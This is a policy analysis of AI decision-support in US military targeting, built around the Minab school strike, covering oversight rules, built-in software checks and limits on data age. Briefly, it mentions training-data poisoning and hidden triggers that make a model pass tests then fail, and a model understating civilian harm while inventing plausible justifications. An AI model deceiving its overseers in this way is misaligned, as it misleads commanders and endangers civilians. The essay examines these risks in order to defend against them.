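Rosen and Anderson-Samways first recommend accountability. Besides the named person and the repeated human reviews described earlier, they would have systems keep logs and readable traces of their reasoning. They would also require lawyers to review decision-support software as a "means or method of warfare", the legal category that covers weapons and the ways forces use them.

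The second is research and testing. They want more money for evaluation now, before the cross-functional team that Congress ordered completes a standard method. They also want defences against an enemy who corrupts a model's training data or plants a hidden trigger that makes the model behave well in tests and then fail in combat. Testers would put systems through simulated "military ranges" that include time pressure and temptations to escalate.

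Third, purchasing standards would require vendors to show that a system resists manipulation and reliably follows its commanders' intent, and possibly that its reasoning traces are faithful, meaning that they reflect how it reached its answer. Faithfulness is hard to verify. The memo warns that a model may understate expected civilian harm because the true figure would complicate the mission, and such a model could also write a plausible explanation for its lower figure.

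The fourth recommendation is training for operators, commanders and technical staff in how these systems fail.

The hardest demand to meet is careful human review of every AI-generated target at every stage. Three reviews per target would have meant 6,000 reviews in those first four days in Iran. Without many more reviewers, the rule could lead to the quick confirmations it is meant to prevent.

### The September hearing

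On 16 September the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan House body that cannot act on bills, held a hearing on military AI. Its co-chairs are James McGovern, a Democrat, and Chris Smith, a Republican. In the hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), the commission lists decision-support systems among the technologies at issue and asks whether existing legal mechanisms are sufficient.

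The witnesses came from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. Oliverio reports that their main warning was that targeting may move faster than people can authenticate it, so human approval alone may not secure control. This supports a rule about what reviewers must do, such as Beyer's second-source clause, more than a rule that a human must approve. No current Pentagon official was on the witness list to explain how reviewers actually work. In November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) was still setting out what lawmakers should ask defense officials about AI in targeting and the protections for civilians.

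### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under a 1980 convention that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. An expert group has been drafting elements of a possible agreement, under a mandate that ran to 2026. It works by consensus, so a single government can block a text. In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross jointly urged states to conclude a binding treaty by 2026, but no such treaty is in force.

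The Geneva talks mostly do not cover decision support. The group's working definition is limited to weapons that identify or select targets and engage them without human intervention, which excludes a system that gives a person a list of targets. In December 2024 the General Assembly asked governments for their views on military AI beyond autonomous weapons, but its resolution is not binding.

*When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, says progress has been slow partly because some powerful countries insisted that existing law and human oversight would be enough, and because many people could treat the dangers as speculative while there were no identifiable victims. The Minab strike changed that attitude, but it is an awkward example for a treaty on autonomous weapons, since people ordered it and old intelligence was probably at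 fault.

### Objections and replies

Officers who favor AI in targeting value it mainly for speed. Votel, a retired general who once led US Central Command, told the military news site Task & Purpose that he supports its use in target selection for that reason. A compulsory second check reduces that advantage.

For most targets the loss seems acceptable. If each of the 2,000 targets in those 96 hours had needed a separate half-hour check, the checks would have taken 1,000 hours of work. That would require ten or eleven analysts on duty at any moment, or just over 30 people working eight-hour shifts. Even if each check took several times longer, the number would be small for a campaign of that size. The objection is much stronger for a launcher that will move in five minutes, when there may be no second source to consult. Beyer's bill would be better with a narrow rule for such cases, such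 as one that accepted an operator's direct look at live video and required a fuller review afterwards.

Another objection is that a US statute does not bind Russia or China. That is true, but the law of war already forbids American commanders to do things that an enemy might do anyway, and few of them want to abandon it. The second-source rule would also let the military find targets as fast as it likes. It would slow only the last step, and some of that delay would save munitions that would otherwise hit the wrong place. A treaty would answer the objection more fully if rivals signed and obeyed it, but they can block one in Geneva, where decisions require consensus.

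The best-founded complaint is that the definitions are too broad. A use of force "involving" an AI-enabled system could, read literally, include a strike by a jet whose maintenance schedule came from a machine-learning program. David Deptula, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it. Limiting the law to AI that controls the kill chain would give it a clear boundary, but would leave out software that selected what the commander saw. The House's Section 1524 offers a better boundary because its test is whether a system is meant to materially influence decisions on force. That would include Maven but not the maintenance program.

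Even with that wording, someone must be able to establish afterwards that AI was used. Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* reports that the Pentagon, when asked about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, said it could not determine whether AI had been used. A duty that applies only when AI is involved is nearly unenforceable without logs, and Beyer's bill does not require them.

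## The view that checks should be built into the system and its procedures

Many engineers, defence researchers and officers think the software and the workflow should enforce as many rules as possible, because people who are tired, hurried or under fire skip rules, including ones they agree with. For example, a form can stay locked until an officer attaches a second source, so the check doesn't depend on the officer remembering an instruction in a manual. Logging should also be built in, because a log helps investigators only if the software was already keeping it when the strike took place.

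The Cove, the Australian Army's professional forum, published a version of the officer's case in 2026. The article asks the reader to imagine being a commander at 2.47 a.m., looking at a target recommended by an ally's software. The commander has 90 seconds to authorise the strike, and the legal officer 30 seconds to advise. No standing procedure covers the situation, so the commander makes one up. The strike goes well, but the writer, who claims to have "been in the room", calls this luck and warns that the next commander may improvise something worse.

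Wei and Shu (2026) argue in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* that the system's architecture should guarantee that people can reject an output and see what shaped it. They consider the phrase "human in the loop" inadequate because a person can be present while the system sets the options. Their paper is conceptual and reports no test. They withhold the implementation as a trade secret, so outsiders can judge the outline but not whether it works.

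### Following one target through the checks

Suppose the software again proposes the walled compound as a vehicle depot. As data come in, Wei and Shu's system grades each source for reliability and attaches a record of the data's origin, or provenance. The commander's screen can then show the image and the intercept behind the recommendation, with their dates and the version of the model that combined them. The commander might notice that two apparently separate reports are based on the same photograph. The Cove's article adds a spoken step, in which the operator reads out the recommendation, its confidence score, the model's identifier and the data's provenance, and the commander acknowledges each one.

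These details have to come from the system's records, not the model's own account. *AI for Military Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, 2025) warns that language models invent justifications that match what the user expects. It cites research in which such explanations made people more likely to accept wrong recommendations.

Before anyone can approve the compound as a target, a software layer controlled by the armed force checks the output against preset conditions and sends doubtful cases to a fuller review. The Cove's article suggests triggers that, unlike the one in Gillibrand's bill, don't depend on the software reporting its own uncertainty. A second officer would have to approve a strike if the collateral damage estimate were high or the recommendation came from an ally's system. If the training data were of unknown origin or the model had just changed, the case would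 get a flag, which would require extra documentation and might trigger a later review but would not stop the strike.

The commander sees an entry on a screen that no weapon can carry out as a command. An authorized person must turn it into an order. Maven already meets this condition, since a person has to click. Separating the entry from the order prevents a software fault from launching an attack, but it does not make a hurried person read the entry.

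Meanwhile the system keeps a log, in which Wei and Shu would record the model and its version, the prompts, the rules that applied, what people changed and the outcome of the action. To show whether anyone reviewed the case, the log should also record what each person had on screen and whether they opened the underlying image. Kwik (2025), in *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, a paper from the Asser Institute in The Hague, compares such records to an aircraft's black box. If the compound turned out to be a clinic, investigators could tell whether the model had misread the image or the analyst had never looked at it.

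An AI model can become less accurate even when its software hasn't changed. Probasco and colleagues give the example of a model that learned to identify flooded buildings from pictures of Houston and might do badly on German or Russian landscapes. To notice such a decline, a force must keep comparing the model's outputs with what was really there. But Kwik, drawing on research by Hathaway and Khan, reports that assessments after a strike are mostly used to decide whether to hit the target again and rarely account for harm to civilians. Monitoring software that relied on those assessments could count a strike that destroyed a clinic as a success.

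If accuracy falls too far, the force must be able to withdraw the model. Tradewind AI's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, part of the Pentagon's Responsible AI Toolkit, calls for procedures to deactivate or roll back a system that does not work as intended, and for conditions for retiring it, set in advance. Wei and Shu propose converting every model's output to a common format, so that another model could take over, and planning for a reduced service if none could. Units would need to rehearse withdrawing the model, because a headquarters that has never worked without it will be slow to give it up in the middle of a campaign.

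Wei and Shu are more concerned with suppliers than with civilians. They wrote in response to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and want a state to be able to replace a model whose maker restricts its use. The design that lets a force replace a faulty model also lets it replace one that refuses a request. Whether the checks protect anyone therefore depends on the rules the force puts into them.

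### CSET's questions for commanders

In their brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Probasco and colleagues put more weight on procedure than on software, and all their recommendations concern people and organisations. They expect AI systems to keep having faults that only human governance can contain. They say a commander should ask about a system's scope, its data and how people interact with it before relying on it.

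Scope means what the system can properly do, and for whom. A prediction of what the enemy will do next deserves more suspicion than a prediction of where a ballistic missile will land, which rests on well-understood physics. A tool that summarises reports for a trained intelligence officer may be unsafe for a senior commander who lacks the background to spot what the summary left out. Chatbots are especially hard to confine to a proper use because they seem able to do almost anything.

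The commander should ask how the developers collected the data, how often they update it, and whether it supports the system's conclusions. Enemies hide their rarest and most valuable equipment, so a model may have few examples of it to learn from. A single sensor that reports constantly can also dominate the data.

The questions about people cover automation bias and confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. CSET also warns of organisational bias. A headquarters may assume that software makes the work easy, cut its staff, and leave those who remain to make rushed decisions. The warning applies to anyone who wants to copy the XVIII Airborne Corps' 20-person cell.

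CSET advises commanders to authorise a system for a particular time, place and context, and to adjust or end its use when conditions change. It also recommends that operators train on the system's limits and that those involved in lethal operations pass an exam. Units would renew their certification regularly and share performance figures with testing experts. Each unit would have a Responsible AI officer, modelled on existing safety officers, to record errors and harms.

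The brief's example of good practice is the US Navy's Close-in Weapons System, which can fire autonomously, but only under strict conditions and a well-known protocol. The principle is sound, but that system only defends a ship, while Maven has more than 100,000 users who use it for many different tasks. CSET's framework also relies on commanders to judge things they may not be able to see. Probasco and colleagues acknowledge that they lack exact information about the inner workings of the systems they surveyed, and that commanders may too. They also do not say how large a fall in accuracy should end a system's use.

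### Britain's directive and iterative assessment

The UK Ministry of Defence has made similar ideas compulsory. Its *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) applies to all the ministry's staff at every stage from early research to a system's disposal, and it covers decision-support tools. Staff must label products made with AI, record the provenance of data from collection until the AI takes it in, and monitor performance in use. If a system behaves outside acceptable bounds, they must take it out of use until someone at the appropriate level has reviewed it. Each use of AI gets a risk rating, which determines how senior the person approving it must be.

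The wording is weaker in the provisions that matter most for targeting. When AI advises an operator, staff "should" identify alternative sources of information, and when AI supports important or risky decisions, a subject expert "should" make additional checks. Staff can also tailor requirements that a system can't meet, provided they assess and manage the added risk.

The ministry has begun putting the directive into practice. UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI* reports that each major organisation in the ministry has appointed a senior officer for responsible AI. However, a resource page on *JSP 936* lists its second part, an ethical risk toolkit, as unavailable to the public, so outsiders can't easily tell how strictly the ministry rates a targeting tool.

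Kwik starts with failures that careful approval misses. In one of his hypothetical cases, officers use a chatbot to help analyse targets. The chatbot has passed its tests, but the officers are under pressure and write in an urgent tone, which causes it to favour speed over accuracy. After a month, an outside organisation reports that many approved targets were civilian.

The chatbot had not changed during that month. It had always been able to react to urgency, but people had only just discovered this, so rules that call for a new review when a system changes would not apply. Kwik proposes iterative assessment, in which every legal approval is provisional and reviewers keep receiving evidence from operations, even if no one has complained.

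Units must also share their failures with one another and with headquarters. In Kwik's other case, drones mistake civilians for targets because of a pattern in their traditional clothing, seen from a certain angle. A platoon that sees this once may call it an accident, while reports from several platoons would reveal that the drones keep misidentifying local people. Until engineers find the cause, Kwik wants commanders to act on the broadest plausible explanation. A commander could ground the drones, or fly them only where no local civilians are present. Flying them wherever nobody wears distinctive clothing would mean guessing that the clothing is the cause. Kwik recommends suspending the chatbot and prefers to retire it even after engineers find the cause, since a model that reacts to urgency may also react to anger.

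CSET gives commanders a way to decide whether to use a system, the British directive creates duties throughout the system's life, and Kwik explains how to learn from mistakes that the other two might not prevent. Only the directive is binding, and it applies to the ministry's staff, who must demand evidence from suppliers. CSET's brief is advice, and Kwik says that his framework is not a binding legal obligation.

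Kwik does argue that once commanders know of a fault, their existing duty to take precautions obliges them to respond. But by his account, a commander who did not know of a risk lacked the state of mind that criminal liability requires. A force therefore has an incentive to keep poor records, because they protect its commanders from liability. A statutory duty to keep and review logs would make it harder for commanders to remain unaware of risks.

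### What US acquisition rules require

US policy has no equivalent directive for decision-support systems, so a lot depends on what the Pentagon asks for when it buys them. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) examines the Software Acquisition Pathway, the main process for acquiring software-intensive systems, using two invented programs. The first, Targeting AI, combines imagery, radar and intercepts to recommend targets to a human operator. The second, included for comparison, is a conventional program that plans fuel-efficient flights.

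They traced both programs through the pathway's planning phase, using the documents in force in November 2025, and looked at five concerns. They coded coverage as "explicit" if the documents gave a direct instruction, such as a required document section or a named role, "partial" if relevant guidance existed but was too vague to apply consistently, and "absent" if there was no relevant guidance.

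For Targeting AI, only testing was rated "explicit". Data governance, cybersecurity and traceability, management after fielding, and human oversight were all rated "partial". The same rules were generally adequate for the flight planner, which suggests that the gaps come from the demands of AI rather than from loose rules for software in general.

The Pentagon had many principles on human oversight, covering accountability and the power to override a system. But the pathway required no oversight plan and had no review point dedicated to oversight. A program could therefore move into development without anyone verifying that an operator could override the system. There was a similar gap in traceability. Without a record linking each release to its data, model and settings, a team might be unable to tell whether a targeting failure came from poisoned data or a flaw in the code.

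Lugo and Davis also describe "procedural flattening", in which a team treats a major change to a model as an ordinary software update and so skips the performance checks it needs. This can happen without anyone deciding to break a rule. Lugo and Davis recommend a separate track for AI within the pathway that requires plans for monitoring, retraining, rollback and renewed authorisation.

The study shows what the rules require on paper, not that Maven or any other real program lacks an override. One analyst did all the coding, and another might have distinguished "partial" from "explicit" differently. The good result for testing is also fragile, because it depends on supplementary guidance that a program office might overlook and on rules that predate the January 2026 strategy.

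### Cost, bypasses and AI that checks AI

Swanson (2024), then a senior Army software official, points out in *The Calculus of Caution* that every check costs money and time. She proposes sorting AI tools into three layers and using the fewest measures that bring the risk down to a reasonable level. That is sensible, but she defines risk as failing to achieve an objective, and says that the potential for harm or injury has to be tolerated at some level. Under that definition, a wrong target would count only to the extent that it hurt the mission. A force that sorted its targeting tools this way would need to add a separate test for expected harm to civilians.

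A more basic difficulty is that whoever runs the software can switch a check off. Some override has to exist, because a locked form could delay a strike on a launcher that is about to fire at troops. Users can also get around a check without switching it off, for example by attaching an irrelevant document in the box for a second source. Senior officials can remove a check for everybody, for instance through the Barrier Removal Board.

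Defenders of these designs can reply that software can record when someone bypasses a check, whereas an officer can ignore a manual without leaving a record. A force could require a second person to approve each override, keep the log where the unit can't edit it, and review overrides afterwards. If a unit overrode the second-source rule in half its cases, a reviewer could find out whether the rule was impractical or the unit careless. These measures work well against haste but do little against leaders who want the checks gone, for whom a statute is a better safeguard.

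Using a second AI model to check the first could ease the shortage of reviewers, but the two may share training data and make the same errors. Suppose a model wrongly labels ten buildings as depots, and a second model normally catches nine in ten such mistakes. If their errors are independent, the second model misses one of the ten on average. If both models learned from the same images, and the same features fool both of them in five of the ten cases, the second model misses those five and a tenth of the rest, for an average of 5.5.

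The British directive addresses part of this problem by requiring developers to keep training, test and verification data separate, and by telling staff to consider how failures might cascade through connected systems. The same principle applies to live checks, where a second model is more useful if it works from a different sensor or a newer picture, as in the before-and-after image comparison that US reviewers can request. Some checks need no AI, such as a limit on data age enforced by an ordinary program. The program can't misread an image, but it depends on someone having entered the right date.

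## How old the data may be: the Minab school strike and limits on data age

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, during lessons. The building had once belonged to the Revolutionary Guard naval base next door, and US targeting data still listed it as military.

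Counts of the dead range from 157 to 182. A UN fact-finding mission reported the lowest, 157 people, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). In March, Michigan Public (2026) reported at least 165 deaths. Iranian officials said at least 175. Iranian state media gave the highest count, 168 children and 14 teachers, according to Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore's CNN report, *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*. The UN mission's count is the most useful because neither government produced it and it separates children from adults.

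The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so the public knows about the cause mainly from unnamed officials, satellite images and letters from members of Congress. Nearly all of this evidence points to old information as the cause. It is less clear why repeated checks missed the mistake, and any limit on data age has to address that too.

### How the school stayed on the target list

The New York Times (2026) compared satellite images of the site and found that a fence was built between the school building and the base between 2013 and 2016. The watchtowers also disappeared, and the site gained three entrances for the public. Someone marked out a sports field on the asphalt and gave the walls a coat of blue and pink. According to Ynet's *Outdated intel likely led US to carry out deadly strike*, online maps labelled the school, and it had a website with information about its students and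 teachers.

An American analyst noticed the change in 2019 and left a note about it. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that the analyst used a digital intelligence tool with no link to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. In a letter published by the U.S. Senate (2026), 25 senators cited press reports that people reviewed the site several more times in later years without updating the database.

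The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps develop targets, then passed Central Command a "target coding" that labelled the building as military. Officers at Central Command used it to create the coordinates for the strike. When the agency's data is old, intelligence officers are supposed to check it against newer imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. The people who briefed the Times in March could not say why nobody had done so, or whether the DIA had newer information all along.

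Iran's navy had not been a top priority for the DIA, which paid more attention to Iran's missiles and to China and North Korea. As a result, the agency probably did less to keep its records on Iranian naval sites up to date. When the war began, the navy was among the first targets.

Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that senior commanders bypassed database alerts about badly outdated intelligence on possible Iranian targets and approved the strikes. Two of his sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says the alerts were part of the platform staff use to develop targets. None of these accounts gives the exact wording of the warning on the school's entry or names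 the person who dismissed it.

Target vetting should have been another chance to catch the mistake, but it is optional under US doctrine. The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether anyone started vetting this site, although Central Command did review its targets before the war. A former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting for strikes on the first day of a campaign. Albergotti's sources could not tell whether anyone had asked for the computer comparison of older and newer images.

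The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reports that the imagery was seven years old, which complicates the usual explanation. That would date it to about 2019, roughly three years after the fence went up and the same year the analyst spotted the school. Unless the image was poor, it should have shown the playground. If the figure is right, the image was recent enough to reveal the mistake, and the label came from a much earlier look. A rule that only barred images more than eight years old would still have allowed the school to be targeted.

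### What remains unpublished

An officer from outside Central Command led the inquiry and submitted a report in April, which Central Command has held since then. A US official told Cohen that investigators needed to look further because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. The senators asked for the complete report by 20 July. Senator Tim Kaine (2026) then wrote to ask what formal procedures analysts have for reporting doubts about a target, and what happens to the target once they report them. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon planned to hold back the findings until after the midterm elections of 3 November. By the end of November, the news media had not reported any release.

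Another source of evidence, a third-stage battle damage assessment, may not exist. DIA analysts almost always carry one out after a noteworthy strike, going through all the satellite imagery and other intelligence, but Cohen found that nobody had ordered one by early July. The US official said the inquiry was meant to replace it, while another of Cohen's sources said both could have happened at once. Cohen also reports that Central Command let only a handful of officers see what the interviews had revealed. If so, officers who were still choosing targets in Iran could not learn from the mistake.

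Admiral Cooper has testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack, but the military has not formally accepted responsibility. President Trump, who at first blamed Iran, said in July that he did not think there could be a conclusive report.

### The dispute over AI's part

In March, officials told the New York Times that the mistake probably came from ordinary human error rather than new technology. Albergotti's sources agreed. They also thought AI might have prevented the strike, since an internet search or a closer look at the satellite images could have revealed the school.

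Bloomberg gave a different account in September, citing people involved in the unreleased internal review. According to EconoTimes's summary, military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, Maven then included the site in its recommended first-day targets, and some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven's recommendations. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, adds that some of them expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. Erfan writes a partisan newsletter, and his headline goes further than the account he retells, in which old intelligence, old imagery and staffing cuts were also to blame. But he does include Palantir's response to Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

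These accounts can be reconciled. Maven generates targets by cross-referencing open sources with closed ones such as the DIA's military databases (Defense One, 2026), so it could have recommended a site that people had mislabelled years before. The original error would still be human, but the officer would have seen the old label as a new recommendation, produced that week by an advanced system. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* raised this possibility in the spring, saying that AI may have "laundered" the error into the strike plan.

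The law of war requires commanders to do everything feasible to verify a target. In *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026), Natali Gbele argues that when software shapes the intelligence, this duty must extend to the software's reliability, and that having a person at the end of the process doesn't satisfy it. The argument is sound even if Maven turns out to have played a small part at Minab, because a wrong entry in a database can spread through any system that reads it.

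How much AI mattered depends on whether people checked less because they believed the software was checking for them. Reliance on AI explains a lot if officers skipped a comparison of images because they assumed Maven had done one, but little if they took the school from a list that predated Maven and used the software only to schedule the strike. The interviews in the unpublished report probably contain the answer. In May, Klare called AI's role unclear, and nobody outside the government has yet seen what Maven displayed for this site.

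Outdated data can lead to deadly strikes even without AI. In 1999, during the Kosovo war, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had used outdated maps and mistaken the building for the headquarters of an arms agency, and military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site. George Tenet, who ran the CIA, told Congress that year that database maintenance had suffered because his staff was spread thin.

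### Target databases and the no-strike list

The main US target database is the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which the DIA oversees. It dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry. The DIA plans to replace it with an automated system, the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS), but The Decoder reports that the transition is years behind schedule. In 2020, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies. At least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the authoritative one. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old.

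A faster database would help only if people kept it up to date. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven in its early years, said that targeting withered as a career field while the military concentrated on counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do the work. He also said that no command has an excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

US forces also keep a no-strike list of places that the law of war or the rules of engagement protect, such as schools, hospitals and places of worship. Staff check proposed targets against it. The list protects correctly identified places well, but it does not protect a school that the databases describe as a naval building. The same problem arose in Belgrade, because the databases that planners used to screen targets did not have the embassy's new address. Finding nothing on the no-strike list therefore shows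 only that nobody has recorded a protected site there.

Target validation has a similar limit. Vetting checks whether the intelligence is accurate, while validation, as US doctrine uses the word, checks whether the target as described is lawful and serves the commander's objectives. A building described as part of a Revolutionary Guard base will keep passing validation no matter how long it has been used as a school. Kaine writes that the school "continued to be revalidated" after the analyst's note. If he is using the word in its doctrinal sense, those reviews may never have checked whether the description was still true.

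### Why a recent edit date can hide old evidence

Later edits and reviews can make an old record look new. An analyst might create a file on a barracks in 2012 after studying satellite images. In 2019, the software automatically attaches a newer image. A clerk corrects the spelling of the street in 2023, and in 2025 an officer confirms that barracks are lawful targets and clicks "reviewed". A planner who opens the file in 2026 sees that it was last edited in 2025, even though nobody has checked the building's use since 2012.

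Moving records from MIDB to MARS could make this worse if the new system dated each record to the day of its transfer, because the whole database might then look a few weeks old.

A useful limit has to measure the time since a person or a tested program last examined new evidence about how the site is being used and reached a conclusion. Correcting a spelling or receiving an image that nobody interpreted would not reset that time. Each building also needs its own date, because examining the naval base's docks again does not show whether a building on the other side of a fence contains a classroom.

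The record should also include doubts about a target. A negative finding such as the 2019 note should suspend the target until someone resolves the disagreement, not just reset the date from which the data's age is counted. This requires connecting the tool where analysts write notes to the database where planners choose targets.

### A simple model of data age

How strict should the limit be? Suppose that a share *r* of sites changes use each year, and that any site is as likely to change this year as next. The chance that a correct record is still correct after *t* years is then e^(−rt), by the same reasoning that gives the decay of a radioactive sample. The chance that it has gone wrong is

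1 − e^(−rt).

Nobody has published *r* for military sites in Iran, so this example uses an invented value of 2 per cent a year and a list of 1,000 targets. If every site was last checked seven years ago, *rt* is 0.14 and about 131 of the records are wrong. If they were all checked three months ago, *rt* is 0.005 and about 5 are wrong.

The 131 changed sites would not all be schools. A depot may have become an empty lot or a military radar station. If one change in ten brought civilians in, the seven-year-old list would contain about 13 such places, and a planner could not tell which ones without checking.

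The model can also produce a limit. Choose the largest share of wrong records that the force will tolerate, call it *p*, and solve for the age at which the error reaches it:

maximum age = −ln(1 − p) / r, which is close to p / r when p is small.

If *r* is 2 per cent and the tolerated error is 1 per cent, the maximum age is about six months. Halving the tolerated error to 0.5 per cent cuts it to about three months.

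A single limit for every target would make little sense, because *r* varies so much. A buried command bunker is unlikely to become a clinic, since converting it would be expensive and serve little purpose. An ordinary building at the edge of a base can change hands as soon as someone moves the fence, and a tenant can leave a rented warehouse at a month's notice. The rates below are also invented, but they show how much the limits would vary.

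| Type of site | Share changing use each year | Records wrong after seven years, out of 1,000 | Maximum age for a 1 per cent error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buried bunker | 0.2 per cent | 14 | 5 years |
| Ordinary building at the edge of a base | 2 per cent | 131 | 6 months |
| Rented warehouse | 10 per cent | 503 | 37 days |

For mobile targets, the limit is measured in seconds. If half of all missile launchers leave a given spot within an hour, the same formula gives a maximum age of about 52 seconds for a 1 per cent error, so in practice the crew needs live video. A limit on data age therefore slows dynamic targeting very little, because the force already needs fresh information to hit the target.

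The tolerated error should also vary with the target. Even a 1 per cent limit would have meant about 130 strikes on wrongly described sites if all 13,000 targets that US forces struck in 38 days had been at that limit. A lone radar on a hilltop can justify a looser limit than a building in the middle of a town, where a mistake is likely to kill many more people.

The model assumes that the last check was correct. If analysts get 1 per cent of sites wrong even with new images, a list checked three months ago has about 15 wrong records, not 5. Ten of them would have been wrong on the day of the check, so no age limit can remove them. The model also treats *r* as constant, but armies that expect an attack scatter their equipment and civilians flee. Records probably go out of date fastest in the weeks before a war, so a check from before the crisis began deserves less trust than its age suggests.

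Anyone with access to the database could measure *r* fairly easily by drawing a random sample of records last confirmed about five years ago and comparing each one with a current image. If 40 out of 500 sites had changed use, *r* would be −ln(1 − 0.08) / 5, or about 1.7 per cent a year. Repeating this separately for bunkers, barracks and warehouses would show which parts of the database most need more staff.

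### A warning, a block or compulsory re-vetting

Once a record passes its maximum age, the software can do one of three things. It can display a warning and let the user continue. It can block the target until a named officer overrides the block and gives a reason. Or it can require an analyst to vet the target again using fresh evidence before any strike.

**A warning** is the least burdensome option, but Minab is strong evidence that it is not enough. If Cohen's sources are right, planners already had alerts about old intelligence, and senior commanders went ahead anyway. Common Dreams, relaying CNN's first report, says that they received messages that the intelligence "needed to be re-vetted". A commander who ignores such messages may not think he is being reckless. In the example with 1,000 seven-year-old records, every target carries a warning, though 869 are still correctly described.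 Someone who dismisses every warning will be right 87 per cent of the time, and will soon stop reading them.

**A block with a named override** makes the problem harder to ignore. It would also make it easier to hold someone accountable after a mistake, because the signed override would establish who knew the data was old. According to Just Security's analysis, which predates the reports about bypassed warnings, a war crimes prosecution was unlikely without evidence of intent, and a charge of dereliction of duty under US military law was more realistic. For that charge, a prosecutor would need to prove only that a person had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and culpably neglected it. The UN mission, by contrast, found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

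But a block might not have saved the school. The people who reportedly chose expediency were senior commanders, who presumably had the authority to override it. They could also have overridden it for the entire list with one signature, which takes seconds, whereas spending two minutes on each of 1,000 targets would take an officer about 33 hours. So the block needs to apply to each target separately, and each override needs a reason specific to that site, not one like "start of campaign" that fits all 1,000.

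**Compulsory re-vetting** is the only one of the three that requires anyone to look at the building again. It takes longer, but the work is manageable for fixed targets. If each new check takes two hours, a list of 1,000 targets would need 2,000 hours, or one working week for 50 analysts. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, so a list of 1,000 is about the right scale. The senators say the administration had spent weeks planning the war.

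Commanders have a serious objection, because the first day matters more than any other. Surprise lets them destroy air defences and headquarters before the enemy can react, and they won't want to leave a missile battery standing because an analyst hasn't finished the paperwork. This is a good reason to vet the batteries first, but a much weaker reason to hit an unvetted building on the edge of a naval base that morning, when the planners could have moved that strike to the second or third day.

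Re-vetting can also miss errors. People reviewed the Minab site several times and left the wrong label in place. An analyst who reads "naval facility" in the old file and agrees only repeats the mistake. The rule should therefore require a recent image or another new source, and require the analyst to describe the building before seeing the existing label. The analyst must also be able to correct the authoritative record, or at least freeze the target, because otherwise the next analyst's note will go unread too.

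Compulsory re-vetting is probably the best rule for deliberate targets, with an override by a named person allowed only for a fixed site that poses an immediate threat, such as a battery preparing to fire. Warnings are still useful earlier, when staff are deciding which records to refresh. Much of this would enforce existing duties. Under US doctrine, targeting officers should use current data and review all sources of intelligence before they accept an old label, as Just Security points out. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) adds that US forces had improved their procedures in recent years by using several intelligence sources and teams that advise on the civilian surroundings. At Minab, the civilian-harm specialists did not assess the site, according to Bloomberg.

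### What changed after the strike

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to the Maven Smart System since the strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), summarising another Bloomberg report. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts work out whether a building is military or civilian. Palantir describes the new functions as a way to find errors "that human review missed". The military has also added more open-source intelligence and strengthened its procedures for reviewing and refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

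A program that compared each target with public maps could have identified the Minab school, which had a label, a website and a painted playground. Some targeting experts suggested such a check to the Los Angeles Times, using services like Google Maps and sending any mismatch to a person. Checking every target every night would take little computing, and fatigue wouldn't make the program less accurate after hundreds of buildings.

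However, Maven can't correct the authoritative databases. If it flags a school and an analyst takes the site off a strike list, the MIDB entry may still read "military" until somebody edits it by hand. Another command or an ally using the same record would get the same error, and the original planners could encounter it again a year later.

Public sources can also be incomplete or wrong. The Minab school was unusually easy to find online, but a village clinic with no website, or a family living in an abandoned barracks, may not appear on any map. An enemy can also add false entries, such as marking an ammunition depot as a kindergarten. An online listing that shows a building as civilian should therefore be enough to halt a strike until someone checks the site, but the lack of a listing should never count as evidence that a building is military.

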